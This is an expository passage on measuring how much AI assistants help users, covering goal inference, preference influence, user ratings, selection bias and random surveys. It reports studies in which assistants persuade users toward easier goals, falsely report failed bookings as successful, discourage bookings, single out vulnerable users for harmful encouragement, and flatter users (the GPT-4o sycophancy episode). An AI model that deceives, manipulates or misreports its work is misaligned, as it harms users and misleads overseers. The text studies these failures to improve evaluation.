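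Inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because behaviour alone cannot establish them. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind. The restaurant example assumes that when the assistant asks which branch the user wants, the answer is always true. Every intent label from a user relies on a similar assumption. This seems safe for a choice of branch, but less so for the user in OpenAI's lava cake example, whose order could be a change of mind or the impulse they had asked the assistant to block.

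Evidence can narrow the possibilities, given a starting assumption. An evaluator could ask 100 people to book branch B and count how many type A by mistake. If ten did, and if people make the same slips when the goal is their own, the evaluator could correct for a 10% error rate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two broader approaches. One adds known human errors to the model of behaviour by hand, and the other learns the model from data. The model need not be perfect, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred goals become wrong.

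### When the assistant influences the goal

An evaluator who knew everything a user wanted at every moment would still have to choose which of those desires to score the assistant against. Suppose a restaurant assistant always books branch A and then persuades everyone who wanted branch B that A is better. The table compares this assistant's value with that of the two earlier assistants.

| Assistant | Value by the goal at the start | Value by the goal at the end |
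|---|---|---|
| Asks which branch | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always books A | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Always books A and persuades users | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Measured against the user's final goal, the persuasive assistant has no regret and looks better than the one that asks. It needs to persuade only about 58% of the users who wanted B to score higher.

The incentive is stronger when one goal is easier to satisfy. If bookings at B succeeded only half the time, an oracle that served users' original goals would score 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The persuasive assistant would still score 0.80 against users' final goals, so its regret would be −0.09. It would appear to beat the oracle because it had persuaded users to adopt the easier goal.

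*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the assistant's actions can change how the user evaluates outcomes. It then compares eight ways of choosing which evaluations count. Each either permits undesirable influence or can make the assistant too cautious to be useful.

In one of their examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he hates the idea of beforehand but approves of afterwards. If the system is scored by his final view, converting him is worthwhile even if it acts only once. If each step is scored by his view at the time, the first step loses 100 points and every later one gains 100, so converting him yields a positive total by the third step.

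Scoring by the goal at the start removes the reward for persuading restaurant users, but it also penalizes honest advice. Suppose a user asks for branch A, learns from the assistant that A has stairs, and chooses B because a guest uses a wheelchair. Booking B would count as a failure because the original goal was A. The rule also gives no guidance for users who had no preference at the start. And it can hold people to old ambitions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant serving his original goal would push him into poetry and keep him there even if he became unhappy.

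A more attractive target is what the user would want on reflection, with good information and no pressure. By this standard, the advice about the stairs would count as help and the persuasion as harm. But nobody can observe that goal directly, and someone has to decide what counts as good information and fair reflection. That decision is easy in CoShop, which treats the item the person actually chose as the right answer. It would be much harder if the user were deciding whether to change careers.

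The evaluator can also accept a set of goals instead of choosing one. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing an assistant to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would rate the result at least as good as having no assistant. This rule protects Bob, but in his case the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The same problem arises in the restaurant example if a table at the wrong branch is worse than no table. If the assistant could persuade a user to switch from B to A, booking either branch would leave one version of the user worse off than no booking.

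Since no single target works everywhere, an evaluator can calculate regret against both the user's first goal and their last. The two figures are both 0.10 for the assistant that asks, but 0.24 and 0 for the persuasive one. A difference this large is a reason to look at what the assistant told users, though people also change their minds unaided. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. An experiment could estimate this by randomly assigning some users to book without the assistant. If 30% of them still wanted B at the end, compared with 5% of the assistant's users, the assistant would have changed the goals of at least about a quarter of its users. The evaluator would still have to read the conversations, because the numbers can be the same whether users learned about the stairs or fell for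 a sales pitch.

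## Ratings and behaviour as stand-ins for help

Developers rarely know what each user wanted, but they can see what users do next. A user may press a thumbs-up button, rephrase the request, copy the reply, leave, or come back the following week. These actions are *proxy signals*, observable stand-ins for benefit to the user. Developers can collect many of them at almost no cost, and use them to compare assistants and train new ones.

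Proxy signals can mislead in two ways, and collecting more of the same signal fixes neither. A signal may measure something other than benefit, such as how pleasant a reply is to read. Or it may measure benefit accurately, but only for an unrepresentative group of users.

### What users' behaviour can show

The table gives the usual reading of each signal and a case in which that reading would mislead the restaurant assistant's developer.

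| Signal | Usual reading | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The user got what they wanted | The user rates the confirmation before noticing that it is for the wrong branch |
| Rephrased request | The reply missed the point | The user's friends have changed the date |
| Copied text | The reply was useful | The user copies the address of branch A and travels there by mistake |
| Abandonment | The user gave up | The user got a table and had nothing to add |
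| Return visit | The assistant is worth using | The user comes back to correct the booking |

Such signals can also agree poorly with one another. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. A language model checked each follow-up message for pleasure or annoyance with the previous reply. It found annoyance in about 7% of users' messages and pleasure in about 1%, and its labels matched human readers' labels 75% of the time. Developers who sounded more annoyed in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15. Mood, habit and the lack of an alternative probably affect both how annoyed developers sound and whether they keep using the assistant.

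The method also couldn't score a third of the conversations, because the user sent one message and left. Some of those users had their answer and others had given up, but their logs look the same. Nam and colleagues warn that when users do write again, their tone reflects what they believe about the reply. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake.

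Even a perfect measure of benefit would supply only one of the two values needed to calculate regret. Suppose a user asks for a quiet restaurant, gets a fairly quiet one and gives the assistant five stars, unaware that a quieter and cheaper place next door had a free table. An oracle would have booked that table, so the assistant has regret, but the user can't report it without learning of the better option. A user who finds every restaurant full may also press thumbs down when the regret is zero, because an oracle couldn't have found a table either.

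### Satisfaction without success

In customer service, a program can often check whether an agent did what the customer asked, so researchers can compare satisfaction with success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had language models play customers in retail and airline tasks. Three people then read 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes and rated how satisfied the customer would be. The task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated at least 5 out of 7 and in 57.3% of all 150, so a good rating did not help predict whether the task had succeeded.

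Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and whether the customer would return were no more informative. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately impaired an agent in various ways. Among these impaired versions, people gave the highest rating, 4.6 out of 7, to one that stopped partway through the task and achieved nothing.

The raters had less to go on than real customers, who can check whether a refund has arrived. Access to evidence made a large difference to an automated judge. This judge, a language model, saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions and was told to consider whether the problem was solved. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that test. But when two agents' true success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it still preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Developers choosing between two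 versions of an assistant often face differences that small.

Real customers who rate a conversation as soon as it ends also lack evidence, because the consequences come later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this delay with 200 people in a simulated online shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again.

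The researchers compared two chatbots, one trained on simulated ratings from the end of the conversation and the other on simulated ratings given after an outcome. True value was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True value | Regretted the decision |
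|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have considered the chatbots equally good. The second rating shows most of the difference, but it still misses some regret in the technical sense. People who bought nothing had no new information when they rated again. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that no television was suitable, they scored 0 where an oracle would have scored 1, and they had no way of finding out. A buyer who paid twice the lowest price for a suitable television learned only that it was suitable, so they may have been delighted even though their true value was 0.5 instead of 1.

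Some effects are hard for users to recognise even when asked about them. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no assigned role, as a friend and as a therapist. As a friend, it agreed more often with the writer's account of events or judgment of other people, and offered fewer alternative interpretations. As a therapist, it did the reverse. Yet 94 members of the public rated the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

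These raters also had trouble spotting the agreement. Two clinically trained annotators both identified it in 30 instances, and a majority of the public raters noticed it in 18 of those. The annotators often disagreed about this behaviour (kappa 0.40), and the raters were judging replies to other people's troubles. Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards, and someone who has been treated unfairly may benefit from being told so. The study is good evidence that helpfulness ratings can overlook a large difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show which behaviour helps more.

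Overall satisfaction with a product is an even less precise signal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of AI chat services and found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between the top three, although the models behind them often change rank on capability tests. The paper suggests that design, price and style may matter more to users than small differences in capability. If so, a developer could raise satisfaction by improving the layout without reducing regret.

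### Training an assistant on its ratings

A signal that tracks benefit fairly well can stop tracking it once developers train an assistant to maximise the signal, because the assistant may learn to produce the signal without providing the benefit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users and a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users usually gave poor feedback if the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

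In the restaurant example, suppose an assistant asks which branch the user wants and then always reports success, even in the 20% of cases when the booking failed. If users rate it immediately, its value appears to be 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. The oracle's true value is 0.80, so the assistant's regret appears to be −0.10. Its real regret is at least 0.10, and more if arriving to find no table is worse than knowing in advance that there isn't one.

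To stop the assistant from lying about bookings, Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant began to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch because users who drop the plan have no failed booking to complain about.

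In another experiment, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while treating the other 98% properly. This would not be visible in an average rating or in the standard tests for flattery and abusive language, on which the trained models often scored no worse than before. Simulated users may reward bad behaviour more readily than people do, but the booking result is easier to believe because it requires only that users dislike bad news and can't see the error.

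In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

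The same kind of signal then misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, and the results looked good. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over such doubts even when the measurements look good.

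The episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with mistakes that users eventually discover, such as a bad purchase. It would help less when someone takes flattering advice and never finds out what better advice would have done for them.

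### Which users give ratings

Even if ratings had none of these faults, and users were satisfied when, and only when, they got what they wanted, the average rating could still be far from the true success rate if users rated successes more or less often than failures.

Let s be the true success rate, and suppose users rate 2% of successes and 6% of failures. The share of ratings that are positive is then

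0.02 × s / (0.02 × s + 0.06 × (1 − s))

Suppose users give a positive rating to 2% of successful sessions and a negative rating to 6% of failed ones. If the assistant succeeds 80% of the time, 10,000 sessions produce 160 positive ratings and 120 negative ones, so its success rate appears to be 57%. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 75% of the time.

Developers could still use ratings to rank assistants if these rates never changed, because a better assistant would always get a higher share of positive ratings. But the rates can easily change. Suppose a friendlier tone makes users complain less, so that they rate only 3% of failures. The assistant that succeeds 80% of the time would then get 160 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, and its apparent success rate would rise from 57% to 73%. The developer would see almost the same improvement as from raising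 true success to 90%, although users had received no more help.

Tone could reverse a ranking. With the original rates, the assistant that always books A succeeds 56% of the time but appears to succeed 30% of the time. If its charm led users to rate fewer than 1.9% of its failures, it would appear better than the assistant that asks.

Real rating rates are about this low, though the seven users of the health coach rated 80% of its turns. Users of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6%. In a chatbot deployment described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%, so about 54% of the ratings were positive. Paid workers who judged a sample of the unrated messages considered 82.5% of them good. The gap is close to the one in the worked example.

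Part of that gap may come from people disagreeing about what counts as good, since individual ratings are less accurate than the example assumes. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), another report on a public chatbot, paid workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

Complaints don't always outnumber praise. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed listeners of an internet radio service that let them rate each song. Of these listeners, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The researchers also asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random, and these got far fewer four- and five-star ratings than the songs listeners had chosen to rate. When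 a listener had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings usually agreed, so the difference came mainly from which songs listeners chose to rate. An evaluator therefore can't assume that ratings make an assistant look worse than it is.

### Why weighting the ratings may not work

Evaluators can try to correct the average rating with inverse propensity weighting, as they do for logged actions. Here the propensity is the probability that a user rates a session. For example, if regular customers rate more of their sessions than new ones do, weighting removes the imbalance, because the log records which customers are regulars.

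Weighting fails when the chance of a rating depends on the outcome, which the log doesn't record for unrated sessions. In the earlier example, the evaluator can see only that 2.8% of sessions got a rating. If the evaluator assigns that propensity to every session, every rating has the same weight and the estimate stays at 57%. Each of the following explanations would produce the same 160 positive and 120 negative ratings from 10,000 sessions.

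| True success rate | Share of successes rated | Share of failures rated |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 57% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

The log shows only that at least 160 sessions succeeded and at least 120 failed, so the success rate could be anything from 1.6% to 98.8%. Statisticians call such ratings *missing not at random*. *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that data of this kind don't determine the quantity of interest, except in some special cases.

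Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An evaluator who is confident that failures are 1.5 to 6 times as likely as successes to be rated can calculate that the success rate is between 67% and 89%. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) developed a more elaborate version of this reasoning. They took answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated 62% of them as good, and simulated users who rated bad answers up to ten times as often as good ones. They also made some topics attract more ratings than others.

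The raw ratings suggested that 26% of answers were good. Weighting by each topic's rating rate raised this estimate only to 38%, because users were still more likely to rate bad answers than good ones within a topic. A statistical model that assumed a plausible range for how much more often users rate bad answers gave 55%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72%. Models without that assumption gave estimates from 30% to 85%, and none of their intervals contained the true share.

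The assumption can also make estimates less accurate. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who rated good and bad answers equally often, the raw ratings were off by only 2.5 percentage points, but the model was off by 12.5. They suggest that a company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback data, but those data contain the number of complaints, not the probability that a dissatisfied user complains. In the restaurant example, there are fewer negative ratings than positive ones, even though failures are three times as likely to get a rating.

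A random sample can supply the missing information. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely users are to rate a given outcome:

P(rated | success) = P(success | rated) × P(rated) / P(success)

The first two terms on the right come from the log, and the third comes from a small random sample. For the restaurant assistant, this gives 0.571 × 0.028 / 0.80 = 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.02, the correct rate.

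The calculation adds nothing if the developer only wants the overall success rate, because the random sample already measures it. It helps when the developer applies the same rating rates to finer questions, such as how the assistant performs in each city. With data from the radio service, Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 ratings of random songs to reweight more than 300,000 ratings that listeners had chosen to give. A model trained on the reweighted ratings predicted listeners' opinions of random songs with about half the average squared error of one trained on the raw ratings. The rates have to stay the same wherever the developer applies them, so a change of tone would require a new sample.

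### Users and requests missing from the log

Even a rating for every session would not represent people who have stopped using the assistant. Suppose that 100 people try the restaurant assistant that always books A, and half of the 30 who want B give up on it within a month. Among the 85 who remain, the success rate is 56/85, or 66%, up from 56%, and the average regret is 0.8 × 15/85, or 0.14, down from 0.24. The assistant hasn't changed, and the figures improved only because 15 people who wanted B left. A developer can avoid mistaking this for a better assistant by following everyone who started in the same month, including those who left.

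People may also keep using the assistant but stop making the kinds of requests that went wrong. If half of all requests are for restaurants with two branches, and regret is 0.24 on those and zero on the rest, average regret is 0.12. If users start phoning those restaurants instead, which the log doesn't record, and such requests fall to a tenth of the total, the average drops to 0.024.

Other users learn to write fuller requests. Someone who always names the branch gets the same result an oracle would give, so no regret appears in the log. But if the effort of naming it amounts to a loss of 0.05 for the user, they are still that much worse off than with an assistant that already knew. These habits also make it hard to compare a new assistant with an old one, because experienced users have adapted their requests to the old one's weaknesses.

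Comparisons between groups of users raise the same difficulties. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017) examined whether Bing served some groups worse than others, using 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people over two weeks. Their four measures included how often people rephrased a search and how many clicks led to at least 30 seconds on a page. Older users appeared considerably more satisfied than younger ones on all four measures.

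Much of the difference came from what people searched for. Older users more often wanted to reach a particular website, which is an easy request to satisfy, and younger users more often entered rare searches. The measures may also mean different things for different people. Someone who reads slowly may need more than 30 seconds to discover that a page is useless, and the measure would count that visit as a success.

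The researchers kept only searches for particular websites in which people of every age group had entered the same words, seen the same results and ended on the same page. After this matching, most of the difference between age groups disappeared. There was no clear difference between men and women before or after it.

This kind of matching suits Mehrotra and colleagues' question, but it would hide regret. They used the most popular final page to identify what people had wanted, and dropped every search that ended elsewhere. Doing the same for the restaurant assistant would mean keeping only users who wanted A and got it, and their regret is zero. The comparison would exclude anyone who wanted something less common or never found what they wanted.

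Feedback in users' own words is similarly selective. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found comments on the assistant's replies in 454 of 1,000 conversations that went beyond a single exchange. But conversations with such comments averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole collection. A user who gets a wrong answer and leaves at once doesn't comment on it.

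### Random surveys and delayed outcomes

The most direct check on all these signals is to ask a random sample of users what happened. For the assistant that succeeds 80% of the time, a sample of 400 users who all reply would give an estimate of about 80%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The 280 voluntary ratings from 10,000 sessions have a standard error of about 3 points, but the success rate they give is off by 23 points.

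As with intent labels, some kinds of users may reply more often than others. If half of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied ones reply, the survey will show 77% satisfied, a far smaller error than in the voluntary ratings. The sample should include people who have left the service and those who sent only one message. Each version of the assistant should get a new sample, so that a friendlier tone isn't mistaken for better bookings.

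A language model is a poor replacement for the survey. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict whether people would like various parts of research reports written for them. The models had examples and the same background material as the users, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The models in Bodhwani and colleagues' study reproduced human ratings much more closely, with correlations above 0.8. This is probably because those raters were outsiders reading the same text as the models, while the readers of the research reports had their own aims.

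The timing of the survey matters as much as the sample. For the restaurant assistant, the best time is the morning after the dinner, when users know whether they had a table at the right branch. Some outcomes can be checked without a survey. The restaurant's system can show whether a booking exists, which would reveal if an assistant had falsely claimed success, and a shop can count returned goods. As with other logged rewards, each check must be made after the same delay for every session.

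Waiting still won't help users who never learn of a better answer, so someone has to show it to them. After the second rating in Liang and colleagues' shop, the researchers could have told everyone the cheapest product that met the requirement. A developer could do the same for a random sample of sessions by rerunning the task with the complete request and asking users which result they would have preferred. Seeing the alternative may make users want it, but their preferences would show how the assistant compares with something close to an oracle, which ratings of a single reply can't show.
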